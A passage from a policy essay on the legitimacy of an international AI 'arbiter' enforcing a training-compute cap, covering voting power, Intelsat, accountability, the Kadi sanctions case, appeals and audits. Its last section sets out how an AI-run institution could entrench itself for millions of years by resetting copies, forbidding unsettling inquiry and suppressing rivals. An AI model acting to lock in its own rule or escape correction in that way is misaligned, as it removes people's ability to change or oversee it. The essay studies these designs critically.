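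But if the project were more dangerous, so that the shutdown was worth 1 unit to each person abroad, C would lose the weighted vote by a billion to 400 million. The result therefore depends on an estimate of the danger, which the two sides already dispute. Everyone would also have a reason to exaggerate their stakes, and if the arbiter measured those stakes, it would be deciding how much say each person has over its own actions.

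A rough version might still work. A treaty could give a country extra votes on whether the arbiter may shut down something on its territory, and count people equally when setting the worldwide cap. Nobody would need to measure each person's well-being, although the negotiators would still argue over how many extra votes to give.

### How much fifteen votes are worth

A seat lets its holder listen and speak. A vote adds to one side's total, and a veto lets its holder block a decision alone. Someone can have a seat and a vote without influencing anything. For example, suppose builders A and B have 45 and 40 votes, and all the outsiders together have 15.

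| Who agrees | Votes | 51 needed | 51 needed and both builders must agree | 86 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 85 | wins | wins | loses |
| A and the outsiders | 60 | wins | loses | loses |
| B and the outsiders | 55 | wins | loses | loses |
| All of them | 100 | wins | wins | wins |

When 51 votes are enough, winning takes any two of the three, so the outsiders' 15 votes are worth as much as A's 45. In the 1960s, the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed measuring a voter's power by counting the winning coalitions that would lose if that voter left. Here each voter has two such coalitions, so each has a third of the power.

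If both builders must agree, the outsiders have no power, because A and B can win without them and neither builder can win with only their help. A two-thirds rule has the same effect here, although such rules are often thought to protect minorities. A and B have 85 votes between them, and neither can reach 67 with only the outsiders' votes. The outsiders get a veto only if the threshold rises to 86, and each builder has one then too.

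The example assumes that about 190 governments vote as a single bloc. If they split into groups with 8 and 7 votes, and 51 votes are needed, A can win with either group, but B needs both. A could then offer one group cheap computing and ignore the other. Outsiders would have to keep voting together despite such offers to keep the power shown in the table.

The value of a veto also depends on what happens when members can't agree. If the builders set the cap before the outsiders joined, a veto would let the outsiders stop the builders from lowering it, but not force them to raise it. If the cap expired every year unless 86 votes renewed it, the same veto would let the outsiders end it.

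A country's influence can also depend on more than its voting rights. The Netherlands could affect the builders' plans without any vote, because the builders need ASML's machines. A country that depended on A for all its chips might have a vote but never dare to use it against A. Most parties to MIRI's draft treaty would not even have a vote on its Executive Council.

### Bargaining clout

AI proposals usually give the most power to countries that are already powerful. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, governments ban training practices everywhere once most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider them unsafe. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, write that the American–Chinese deal would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. C has neither, so the deal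 might not include it.

In the scenario's example from 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten each other and yell until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the plan has no decision procedure. The plan explains how each side could destroy the other's computing, but says little about how they would settle a disagreement before that point. Agreements are usually meant to limit bargaining, as the WTO's dispute settlement system does. The critique argues that either country would be unlikely to sign a deal without a decision procedure, and that any procedure acceptable to one would probably be unacceptable to the other. If other nations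 had votes, the United States and China would have to trust them to break ties.

Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and thought it had made the best choice. He invited the critic to suggest something better than power politics, and argued that even a loose arrangement would improve on the status quo because AI research would be transparent. Such an arrangement would probably be better than an uncontrolled race, but his reply does not answer C's complaint, because C could still have no say.

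The phrase "a majority of nations" makes the rule sound more open than it is. In the voting example, a simple majority gave the outsiders a third of the power because A could not stop B from winning with their help. In Plan A, each great power can threaten to destroy the other's data centres if it loses a vote, so the two would probably have to agree on anything important, and the outsiders' votes would seldom matter. Having bargaining power is also very different from having a stake in the outcome. C might have a great deal to lose from a ban but no way to make the others take that into account.

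Plan A tries to help outsiders in other ways. The public could see how companies train their models, and firms in more countries could catch up with the leaders. Countries whose firms caught up would gain influence over time. That influence might eventually serve C better than a vote it could not use, but the great powers would still decide how quickly anyone caught up.

### Intelsat for AGI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, gives a more definite answer. It proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would lead the project, so it would not be an arbiter between equal rivals. But the project would control the world's most powerful AI and enforce limits on everyone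 else's, so it raises the same question about votes.

The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China and Taiwan could join later. Votes would follow each member's share of ownership. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 23 percent would be for sale to other members, including companies, though companies would not get votes. The last 10 percent would be set aside for countries in good standing, half divided equally among them and half by population. Forethought calls the choice of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to put any international check on AGI.

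Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says the central idea is to give other countries real influence over only a few major decisions. These include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its values, when to release a model, whether a country is in good standing, whether to change the treaty, and how to enforce it. The limits on values should, for example, stop the AI from being loyal to one country or person. A major decision would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

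If all the equity carried votes, the United States and the other founders would have 67 percent, just over the two-thirds needed to pass a decision. Everyone else would have 33 percent and could not block them. At the beginning, other countries might have even less. Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that the 10 percent set aside for non-members carries no votes. If nobody had yet bought any of the remaining 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the 67 voting points, or 78 percent, enough to pass decisions alone.

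The only voting check left would be the requirement that at least six of the nine founders agree, which the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix omits. Each founder could also use kill switches in the project's data centres, and nobody could decrypt the AI's weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These physical checks might restrain the United States better than votes would, but only founders would have them.

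If about 180 countries with 7.5 billion people shared the 10 percent by population, C, with 50 million people, would receive only about 0.06 percent of the equity. A seat on the board would require more than 1 percent of the investment. C could still train its language model, because the proposed limit of 10²⁷ operations is 250 times the size of its training run.

### How the real Intelsat changed its votes

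Intelsat was set up in 1964 to build the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the deal behind it, in which the United States traded later influence for speed and early control. The United States had a large technical lead and negotiated mainly with Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. It kept developing countries out of the talks, partly because it expected them to want one vote per country.

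The founding treaty gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the investment. Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61 percent for the United States, 8.4 percent for Britain and 6.1 percent each for France and West Germany. Newcomers could hold at most 17 percent together, which would still leave the United States with about 50.6 percent.

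Important decisions needed the votes of the United States, the largest member, plus another 12.5. If the members could not agree on certain urgent matters within sixty days, only 8.5 additional votes were needed. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the United States could then act with their support even if all of Europe objected. Britain had 8.4, just too few to provide the additional votes alone. According to Forethought, the members made most decisions unanimously in practice, although countries may agree more readily when they know they would lose a vote.

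The treaty also required talks on a permanent arrangement, which began in 1969. COMSAT (1973), the company that held the American share, reported in its staff magazine that Intelsat had 83 signatories by December 1972, but that the 17 members at that month's committee meeting represented only 45 of them. The permanent treaty took effect in February 1973, and the United Nations published it as the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981).

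Under the new treaty, no member of the board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and the other members shared any excess equally. A decision could pass with two-thirds of the votes and at least four members, or with the support of all but three members, regardless of their voting shares. This second route meant the United States could no longer block a decision alone. Groups of at least five small investors from the same region could claim a seat on the board, up to a limit. Every state had one vote in a separate assembly, which discussed general policy and decided on amendments. By the mid-1990s, the American share of the investment had fallen to 19 percent, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

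Intelsat shows that a dominant founder can accept a smaller share without a war or a collapse. But the United States had reasons that an arbiter's builders might lack. It wanted the goodwill of developing countries during the Cold War, needed other countries to build or accept ground stations, and expected its technical lead to shrink. Builders whose arbiter already controlled the world's data centres might grow stronger, and would then have less to gain from giving up votes. Forethought itself accepts that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its dominance in AI increases.

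### Public authorship without a vote

The builders might instead say that C doesn't need votes if the arbiter's rules are good. The philosophers Eva Erman and Markus Furendal resist this view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*. They think discussions of AI governance focus too much on good outcomes and neglect how decisions are made, and that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum. They also distinguish the governance of AI, in which people make rules for AI systems, from governance by AI, in which the systems make decisions, and they argue that handing certain kinds of decisions to AI would damage legitimacy. An arbiter would involve both kinds of governance. One could accept their argument and still let a machine count the operations in a training run, as long as people with a democratic mandate chose the cap.

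Instead of voting, the public could write the principles that the AI follows, which developers often call its constitution. Abiri proposes this in *Public Constitutional AI*. He thinks a company's own principles lack authority because no political community wrote them, and that ordinary citizens should deliberate on the principles instead. This could give people in C some influence over an arbiter's rules before it enforced them.

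Anthropic, an AI company, tried something similar in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. A model trained on it showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's version, and performed about as well at language and mathematics. The experiment shows that the public can write principles a developer can use. But all the participants were American, and Anthropic decided how to turn their suggestions into training. In another article, Erman and Furendal argue that technology companies can make AI governance more transparent and accountable, but lack the right kind of authority to make it democratic.

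A citizens' assembly could include more of the world. Its organisers choose members by lottery, give them time to question experts, and ask them for recommendations. In 2021, a Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen roughly in proportion to where people live, discussed the climate crisis and presented its conclusions at a UN summit. Governments had no obligation to follow them. With 100 seats for 8.3 billion people, C's 50 million would get 0.6 seats on average, so the lottery might give them none. A larger assembly would fix that, but most people would still have to accept the judgement of strangers they did not choose, which is the more basic problem.

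The political philosopher Cristina Lafont makes a similar objection to giving such assemblies the power to decide. Members may change their minds after weeks of discussion, but people who did not hear that discussion have no particular reason to defer to them. Assemblies seem more useful when they propose and others decide. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. The ban ended only after 66 percent of voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. An assembly on the arbiter could draft several possible caps, but the outsiders would still need a way to choose or reject one.

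### Predicting what absent people would say

AI could also simulate the people who are missing. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and built an AI model of every participant. The models reproduced the participants' answers to a large social survey 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The builders could try to make similar models of people in C, ask the models about a proposed cap and present the answers as consultation.

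Small errors could change the outcome. Suppose 52 percent of C's adults would reject the cap and 48 percent would accept it. The models wrongly record 10 percent of the people who would reject it as accepting, and 2 percent of those who would accept it as rejecting. They are right about 94 percent of people, yet they wrongly predict that 52 percent would accept the cap. A bias like this could easily go unnoticed if the builders trained the models and nobody held a real vote to check them.

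Better models would remove that error, but the consent would still be hypothetical, like the imaginary contract that Dworkin rejected. Even if your sister can always predict which flat you would rent, she can't sign a lease for you unless you have asked her to. Authorising someone is an act, such as signing, voting or appointing, and you can refuse, attach conditions or change your mind before you do it.

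A prediction could even leave C worse off in negotiations. If the builders learned from the models that C would accept a cap in return for as little as 40 units of computing, they would have no reason to offer more. C's own negotiators might have held out for 60.

People could choose to be represented by AI. A farmer in C with no time to follow the arbiter's decisions might appoint an AI system to vote for her. She could check its votes and dismiss it if she disagreed with them. Its authority would come from her appointing it and being able to dismiss it, not from how accurately it predicted her views. People not yet born cannot appoint an AI system, so one that voted for them would not have this authority.

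Simulations would still help the builders find objections they had missed. If models of Sámi reindeer herders predicted strong opposition to a data centre, the builders would have a good reason to stop and talk to the herders. They would still have to ask even if the models predicted agreement, because the herders can answer for themselves.

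## How outsiders could hold the arbiter to account

Even if Country C never gets a vote on the training cap, it will want some way to challenge the arbiter when its data centre is shut down. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, ask how anyone can restrain powerful institutions without global elections. They call an institution accountable if some people have the right to hold it to a standard, judge whether it has met that standard and penalise it if it has not. Those people therefore need information about what the institution does.

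Accountability requires both sides to recognise the standards and the right to judge. If C's hackers knocked out part of the arbiter in revenge, they would only be using force. A veto isn't accountability either, because it blocks a decision in advance, while accountability comes afterwards. But an institution that expects a penalty may behave better from the start.

### Answering to the builders or to the governed

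Grant and Keohane distinguish a delegation model of accountability, in which the powerful answer to whoever gave them their power, from a participation model, in which they answer to the people their decisions affect. The two can conflict. The World Bank answers to the governments that fund it, and Grant and Keohane note that senior officials who badly antagonise the American government have had to resign. The Bank's critics think it should answer to the poor people whose lives its loans change. Grant and Keohane conclude that such organisations are more accountable than critics suppose, but mainly to powerful states.

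An arbiter could likewise answer fully to the United States and China and not at all to C. Suppose outsiders carry out 1,000 large training runs a year, and 20 of them break the cap. On a strict setting, the arbiter catches 19 of the 20 but wrongly stops 30 lawful runs. On a lenient setting, it catches 17 and wrongly stops 3. The builders lose little when the arbiter wrongly stops a run in C, so they will prefer the strict setting. Outsiders might accept two more missed violations to avoid 27 wrongful stops, though the missed runs could endanger them too. But if only the builders can penalise the arbiter, the outsiders' preference will not affect the setting.

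### Seven mechanisms

Grant and Keohane list seven ways in which institutions and states already have to answer for what they do.

| Mechanism | Example today | Who could use it on the arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | The UN Secretary-General disciplines a subordinate | The builders, if they keep an override |
| Supervisory | Governments on the World Bank's board restrain its management | A board of builder governments |
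| Fiscal | A country withholds its UN dues | Whoever supplies money, electricity and chips |
| Legal | The International Criminal Court tries an official | A court, if the arbiter obeys it |
| Market | Investors stop lending to a government | Customers of the builders' AI companies |
| Peer | One organisation checks another's claims | Foreign experts with their own AI systems |
| Public reputational | The United States loses goodwill by acting alone | Anyone with reliable information |

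The builders would control the hierarchical and supervisory mechanisms and most of the fiscal one, but even they would find these awkward to use. If the United States alone could override the arbiter, China would not trust it, so an override would probably need both governments. Even if C then persuaded one of them that the arbiter had made a mistake, nothing would change unless the other agreed.

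Outsiders could try the market, peer and reputational mechanisms. Most of the world's people live outside the two states most likely to build the arbiter, and a boycott could hurt the AI companies that helped to build it. But C cannot switch to a different arbiter, and its people might find the builders' products hard to give up.

Checking by peers can work well against an organisation that needs to be believed. In 1995 Greenpeace alleged that the Brent Spar, an oil platform Shell planned to sink, held 5,000 tons of oil. An independent certification body later broadly confirmed Shell's far lower estimate, and Greenpeace had to admit its mistake. It had to care about the result because it relied on donors and the press. Experts in other countries could likewise recount the operations in C's training run, but the arbiter could carry on enforcing the cap even if the recount embarrassed it.

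Reputation often fails against great powers too. France, Germany and Russia tried to deny legitimacy to the invasion of Iraq in 2003, but the United States invaded anyway. Grant and Keohane found that peer and reputational pressure are the only kinds a very powerful democracy consistently faces from abroad. The main exception they saw was the WTO, which could issue binding rulings against its strongest members.

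Most of these mechanisms work through the threat of losing something the institution needs, such as money, staff, customers or goodwill. An arbiter with hard power might need none of them. It could keep running on its own data centres after a government stopped paying for it, at least until its chips wore out. Grant and Keohane observe that people need power of their own to hold the powerful to account, and that weak states and their publics usually lack it.

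Outsiders could still press the builders for as long as the builders can change the arbiter, or they could insist that it be designed to obey an outside court. Both routes depend on bargaining before the arbiter is switched on, while the builders still need other countries' chips, land and signatures. C has little to bargain with, so it would need help from a country like the Netherlands.

Sanctions would also have to take a different form, because an official at the World Bank may fear for her career, but it's unclear that an AI system would fear anything. The penalty for a bad arbiter would have to be retraining, narrower powers or replacement. The people who designed and instructed it should face penalties too, or they could blame every mistake on the machine.

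### The man on the list

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was in a position much like C's. On 19 October 2001, about five weeks after the September 11 attacks, a committee of the UN Security Council put him on a list of people associated with Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda or the Taliban. Every UN member had to freeze his money. Nobody had given him a hearing or shown him the evidence, and no court had authority over the committee. The European Union (EU) copied the list into its own law, so banks across Europe froze his accounts.

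Kadi sued in the EU's courts, and in 2005 the lower court ruled against him. It reasoned that EU countries had to obey the Security Council, and that a European court could not review what they did to comply, except to check it against a few overriding rules of international law.

The European Court of Justice reversed the lower court's decision on 3 September 2008. According to its press release, *Court annuls the Council regulation freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat's funds* (2008), the judges reviewed only the European regulation, not the UN resolution. But they held that no international agreement could excuse the EU from respecting fundamental rights in its own laws. The EU had never told Kadi the evidence against him, so he could not defend himself before the authorities or in court. The judges annulled the regulation as it applied to him.

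The court also took security seriously. The authorities did not have to warn Kadi before freezing his money, since a warning would let a suspect move it, but they had to give him their reasons as soon as possible afterwards. The court kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure, and it accepted that the freeze might turn out to be justified.

The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of the UN committee's reasons, considered his reply and froze his money again. He went back to court. The lower court, by then called the General Court, annulled the new regulation in September 2010, again because it breached his rights of defence, as Agence Europe's *General Court annuls counter terrorism regulation* reported. The UN removed him from its list in October 2012, after almost eleven years, and the European Court of Justice finally ruled in his favour in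 July 2013.

### An ombudsperson for the sanctions list

Grant and Keohane wrote in 2005 that world politics had no ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against those in power. According to the United Nations, the Security Council created one in December 2009 for the sanctions list at issue in the Kadi case, fifteen months after the first judgment in that case. Many lawyers think the judgment was a main cause, because European governments could no longer be sure their courts would let them enforce the list.

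The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, interviews the person who wants to come off the list, and makes a recommendation to the committee. At first the committee could ignore it. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after sixty days, unless the whole committee agrees to keep the name or a member refers the case to the Security Council.

The Office of the Ombudsperson (2024) reported that by 26 September 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases through this process and granted 71 of them, or 70 percent, removing 66 people and 28 organisations from the list. This does not show that 70 percent of the names on the list were mistakes, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to apply, and the Ombudsperson asks only whether there is enough reason to keep someone on the list now, not whether the committee was right to add them.

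The process has slowed. The Office of the Ombudsperson (2021) had counted 65 successful petitions by December 2021, and less than three years later the total had risen by only six. No new petitions arrived in the six months before the 2024 report, which suggested that many listed people might not know the office exists.

The procedure is also slow. Yassine Chekkouri's case reached the committee in June 2023, and he came off the list fourteen months later. In the two cases completed during the six months the report covers, seven governments never answered the Ombudsperson's requests. Some evidence is classified, so petitioners receive a redacted report. The Ombudsperson complained that the office still lacked full autonomy within the UN, and that a cash shortage threatened the interviews its judgements depend on.

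Kadi's remedy worked mainly because the European Court of Justice was outside the Security Council's control. The Council did not choose or pay the judges and could not overrule them. Their judgment also had practical force because the Council needed European banks to freeze Kadi's money, and those banks followed European law.

C's courts would have no such hold over the arbiter. If C's supreme court declared the shutdown unlawful, the data centre would stay off, because the arbiter had switched it off without help from anyone in C. C would therefore need judges who are independent and who also have something the arbiter needs.

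### Reasons the governed can check

To challenge a decision, C first has to know how the arbiter reached it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern through AI owe explanations to the people they govern. He starts from the claim that one person's power over another is always suspect, because it threatens the other's freedom, makes them unequal and takes decisions away from them. To overcome this objection, those with power must use it for good ends, follow proper procedures and have a right to hold it. Lazar adds that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether the procedures were followed and whether those in power have the right to it. If they can't, he thinks the power is not legitimate even if nobody is misusing it.

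In one of his examples, a town appoints 100 litter constables, but a computer picks them in secret and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. She cannot prove that she is a constable, so her order seems to give you no reason to obey. An engineer in C could be in the same position if her screen showed an order to stop training and she could not tell whether it came from the arbiter, a foreign spy agency or a criminal.

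Lazar argues that people need to know which rule an AI model applied, what evidence it used, whether it treats similar cases alike and who authorised it. He does not ask for an account of everything that happens inside the model. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent debt notices to people who had received benefits. It spread their income evenly over periods in which they might have earned nothing, which made it look as if they had been overpaid. People could identify the fault without examining a neural network, because it lay in a rule that the system should not have applied.

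One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would take a drug that works better over one that doctors understand better. Lazar replies that we accept the less understood drug because trials have tested it and because doctors usually want their patients to recover. Neither condition would hold for C, because nobody could let half of all suspected dangerous runs go ahead to see how many ended in disaster, and the builders' interests may conflict with C's.

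Another of Lazar's replies could hurt C. He accepts that an army need not explain its AI-assisted decisions to its enemies, although it should explain them in a secure setting to representatives of its own citizens. The builders could call C an adversary and send their explanations only to Washington and Beijing. But an army does not claim that enemy soldiers have a duty to obey it, so builders who treat C as an enemy give up their claim to authority over it. If they keep that claim, C's people belong to the community that the arbiter governs, and on his argument they are owed reasons.

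Explanations would not give the arbiter the authority it lacks, however. Lazar wants a record that traces each decision back to the people who authorised it. In C's case, an accurate record would lead back only to two foreign governments. The secret terms of Consensus-1 could not be traced even to both governments, since China's did not know about them.

### Appeals for show

An explanation is of limited use to C if nobody can reverse the decision. Abiri (2026) proposes in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people affected by an important AI decision should have an easy way to challenge it, a prompt review by an impartial body, and a remedy that corrects any mistake. Deadlines should be short and public, and silence from the reviewers should not count as a refusal. The organisation under review must not decide which cases the reviewers hear or what records they see. A public register should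 show how often appeals succeed and whether they lead to better rules.

Abiri, writing about perceived legitimacy, warns that institutions can win it with procedures that change very little. In a study he cites, orderly legal procedure made online censorship seem more legitimate to Chinese respondents, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Letting people speak and treating them respectfully had a larger effect. The builders could therefore persuade many people in C to accept the arbiter by publishing orderly rules and offering a courteous appeals process, even if appeals changed nothing. C can better judge the arbiter by checking whether appeals ever change what it does.

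Some AI developers already want their systems to value accountability. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to judge the legitimacy of someone's power by considering whether they gained it through a process widely recognised as fair, whether others can check, contest or undo it, and whether they are open about what they are doing. An arbiter that allowed no appeal would do badly on this test, even if it applied the cap fairly.

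An arbiter trained on such principles might refuse an order from its builders to ignore C's appeals. That would be useful, but C could not safely rely on it. Published principles do not show how a model applies them, as Lazar notes of an earlier version of Claude's constitution. They also give C no judge to appeal to when it disputes the arbiter's favorable assessment of its own conduct.

### An appeal for Country C

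Suppose C's data centre can perform 10²³ operations a day. Its run of 4 × 10²⁴ operations would take forty days and cross the cap of 10²⁴ on the tenth. The arbiter notices this and wants to disable the building, which also holds hospital records. A workable right of appeal would start with rules published long before then.

Honest engineers cannot follow a cap they are not allowed to read, so the rules should be public. They should state the cap, how the arbiter counts operations, the penalties and which cases are urgent. The builders would object that publishing the rules helps people evade them. C, for example, could train the same model in five stages of 8 × 10²³ operations, each under the cap. The builders could answer most of this objection with a rule that counts all the stages of one model together, and they could keep their detection methods secret.

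When the arbiter acts, it should give C its reasons within a day. The notice would include the estimated size of the run, the margin of error, the evidence, the rule applied and instructions for an appeal. In a close case, such as a run measured at 1.05 × 10²⁴ operations with a possible error of 10 percent, the true figure might be under the cap, but C's run is far too large for that defence.

The builders would object that a notice giving detailed reasons could expose a spy in C's government, and they might well be right. The court could let a security-cleared lawyer see the secret evidence on C's behalf, although C could not then discuss that evidence with its own lawyer. If the builders would not show the evidence to the judges, the judges should decide the case without it. The European Court of Justice took that position in its 2013 Kadi judgment.

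C also needs to know whether the arbiter treats other countries the same way. To check, outside auditors would need its logs, with copies stored in several countries so that nobody could secretly rewrite them. If 1 percent of the arbiter's decisions broke its own rules, a random sample of 300 decisions would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation. The auditors could also give a test copy of the arbiter the records of C's run with the country changed to the United States. If the verdict changed too, C would have strong evidence of bias.

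The logs would contain military and commercial secrets from every country, including C, and might show an attacker where the arbiter is weak. The builders would therefore probably want to admit only their own auditors. A compromise is to let outside auditors choose the samples and examine them in a guarded building, without taking copies. Audits would be slower, and some secrets might still leak. Sampling would also miss a rare but serious abuse unless the auditors could investigate specific complaints.

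### Stopping the run without punishing C

C cannot reasonably ask to continue training while it appeals. Its run crosses the cap with thirty days left, so C could finish during a thirty-day appeal. The arbiter should be able to pause the run immediately and have inspectors seal the partly trained model. But the hospital records should stay online, and the arbiter should not disable the building or impose any other lasting penalty until the appeal is over. This follows the Kadi judgment, which allowed assets to be frozen without warning but required a fair chance to challenge the freeze.

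The builders would object that C might use the delay to copy the model or hide equipment. In an emergency, such as an AI system that was already spreading to other computers, the arbiter could act first and be reviewed later. Judges would have to check that the arbiter did not call every case an emergency. The builders might also fear endless appeals, but C would gain little by dragging out a case while its run was paused.

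The pause would be hard on C if the judges took fourteen months, as the Ombudsperson's process did for Chekkouri. The pause should therefore end after thirty days unless the judges find a credible danger and extend it. Overworked judges might let a dangerous run restart, but the builders could reduce that risk by paying for enough judges.

Those judges should not owe their jobs to the builders. The states outside the project could elect nine of them for single terms, and no judge from C would hear C's case. The builders would object that the outsiders might elect judges who resent the great powers or pass secrets to their own governments. They could reasonably demand security checks and the right to reject a few candidates, but appointments should not require their approval. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to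 hear new cases. This greatly weakened the exception that Grant and Keohane had found in 2005. Withholding money can also stop a court from hearing cases, so the builders should pay for the court years in advance.

If the judges find that the arbiter made a mistake, C should receive compensation. If a pause costs a data centre's owner $2 million a day, a wrongful thirty-day pause costs $60 million. Compensating for 30 such mistakes a year on the strict setting described earlier would cost the builders $1.8 billion, compared with $180 million for 3 mistakes on the lenient setting. This would give the builders a reason to care about false accusations. They would object that it might push the arbiter to let dangerous runs through, and it could if the sums were too large. Paying from a fixed fund would reduce that pressure, but it would also reduce the builders' reason to prevent mistakes.

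C would probably lose part of its appeal. Its run was four times the cap, and a court that applies the rules cannot raise the cap, which is up to whoever has voting rights. C could still argue that it never accepted the treaty, that the run was harmless, or that disabling a building full of hospital records was disproportionate. The judges could consider those arguments only if the arbiter's founding treaty allowed it, and the builders would have strong reasons to write a treaty that didn't.

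### A court that the arbiter needs

All of this fails if the arbiter can ignore the court's judgment. The builders could give the judges the kind of power that European law had over Kadi's banks. If the arbiter works through special chips, as Consensus-1 does, the builders could design the chips to accept a temporary pause on the arbiter's order alone, but a longer shutdown only with the court's digital signature. Each of the nine judges would hold part of the signing key in a different country, and five would have to agree to sign.

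This would make the arbiter somewhat less secure, because a government could bribe or threaten five judges, or attack the places where they keep the key. The builders would also object that they built the arbiter to avoid human judges who hesitate, and that this design brings them back. Their objection is strongest for dangerous projects that restart as soon as a pause ends. It is weakest for ordinary penalties, because a delay of a few weeks rarely matters.

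The lock would also protect only against penalties imposed through the chips. An arbiter with missiles could destroy C's data centre without anyone's signature. If the builders want outsiders to have a real appeal, they should give the arbiter control over computing and leave heavier weapons to governments, even though governments may refuse to use them. Such an arbiter would be worse at stopping a state that made its own chips in secret.

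The builders might accept an outside court out of self-interest, since each would worry that the other had sabotaged the arbiter and neither would trust the other's judges to decide. A court that neither controlled could hear an American complaint about Chinese tampering as well as C's complaint about its data centre. But the builders could give each other the right to bring cases and deny it to C, so outsiders would have to secure access before the arbiter began work.

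## People not yet born and rules that may never change

If outsiders secure access to a court before the arbiter starts work, a girl born in Country C in 2060 may benefit, but she will have had no part in securing it. Living outsiders can refuse to sign, protest, or withhold land and chips while the builders still need them, but she cannot consent to the arbiter, vote on it, appeal against it or retaliate before she is born. By the time she can, its designers may be dead. About 132 million people are born each year, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026), so the arbiter would soon have a great many subjects who were born too late to be consulted.

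It is even hard to say that the arbiter harms the girl in C, because without it she might not exist. Suppose her parents met only because the arbiter shut down the data centre where her mother worked, and her mother moved to another city. If the builders had designed a different arbiter, her parents would have had children with other people. As long as her life is worth living, the builders' choice has not made her worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It weakens complaints about harm more than complaints about authority. A woman born into slavery may object to being someone's property even if her parents would never have met as free people, and the girl may likewise object that nobody gave the arbiter a right to rule her.

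### A majority by 2066

People born under the arbiter would become the majority sooner than talk of "future generations" suggests. Half of all people are younger than the median age, so this happens once the arbiter is older than the median person. The median age is 31 today. Chamie (2025), in *The Worldwide Demographic Ageing Transformation*, expects it to reach 36 by mid-century, and Our World in Data's *How old are you compared to most people?* gives a United Nations projection of 41.2 for 2090, which implies a rise of about 0.13 years per year after mid-century. If the arbiter starts work in 2028, as Consensus-1 does in the story, it would be 38 years old in 2066, when the median age would be 36 + 16 × 0.13, or about 38. After that, most people alive would have been born under it.

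Young countries would be the first in which most people had been born under the arbiter. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where Chamie expects a median age of 20 in 2050, this would happen before that date. In South Korea, where the median age will be 57 by then, it would happen in the late 2080s. So the countries least likely to help design the arbiter would mostly be the first in which hardly anyone could remember a choice about it. If AI helped people live much longer, all these dates would be later.

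### How an institution could last for millions of years

By 2066 the majority might want a different arbiter. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that it could become technically possible to build an institution that nobody ever changes. They assume AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They also suggest that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems, much like the arbiter, that embody a compromise, and give those systems the military means to enforce it.

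The institution would need a perfect memory of its purpose, and written documents would not hold enough detail. Nobody can now work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a new technology, because they did not record enough of their views. But an institution could store a whole mind, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant, and consult it about each new case. Extra copies would protect it from decay. If each copy of a stored number has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. Keeping copies on several continents would also protect the mind from an earthquake.

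The institution would then need staff whose goals stayed the same. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an AI's values might change as it learns about the world, so they suggest ways to catch this. The institution could frequently reset its AIs to a tested state, have fresh copies supervise experienced ones, and let many copies vote. If C's engineers invented a kind of computer that the drafters of the cap had never imagined, the arbiter could start an untouched copy of its original judge, describe the machine to it in several ways, and ask whether the cap applies. An institution determined to prevent change could even forbid lines of philosophical inquiry that might unsettle its AIs' values, which could then survive even if they made no sense on reflection.

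Finally, the enforcer would need protection from everyone else. If it had uncontested military and economic dominance, it could run far more loyal AIs than there are people and watch anyone who might threaten it. It would probably have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or escaping into space. Natural disasters large enough to destroy it everywhere at once are extremely rare.

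Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if "a large majority of the world's economic and military powers" set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The United States and China have a little over two-fifths of the world's economic output and about half of its military spending, so the two alone might not be a large majority. But their lead in AI could matter more than those shares, and a few allies would make up the difference, so C's agreement would not be necessary.

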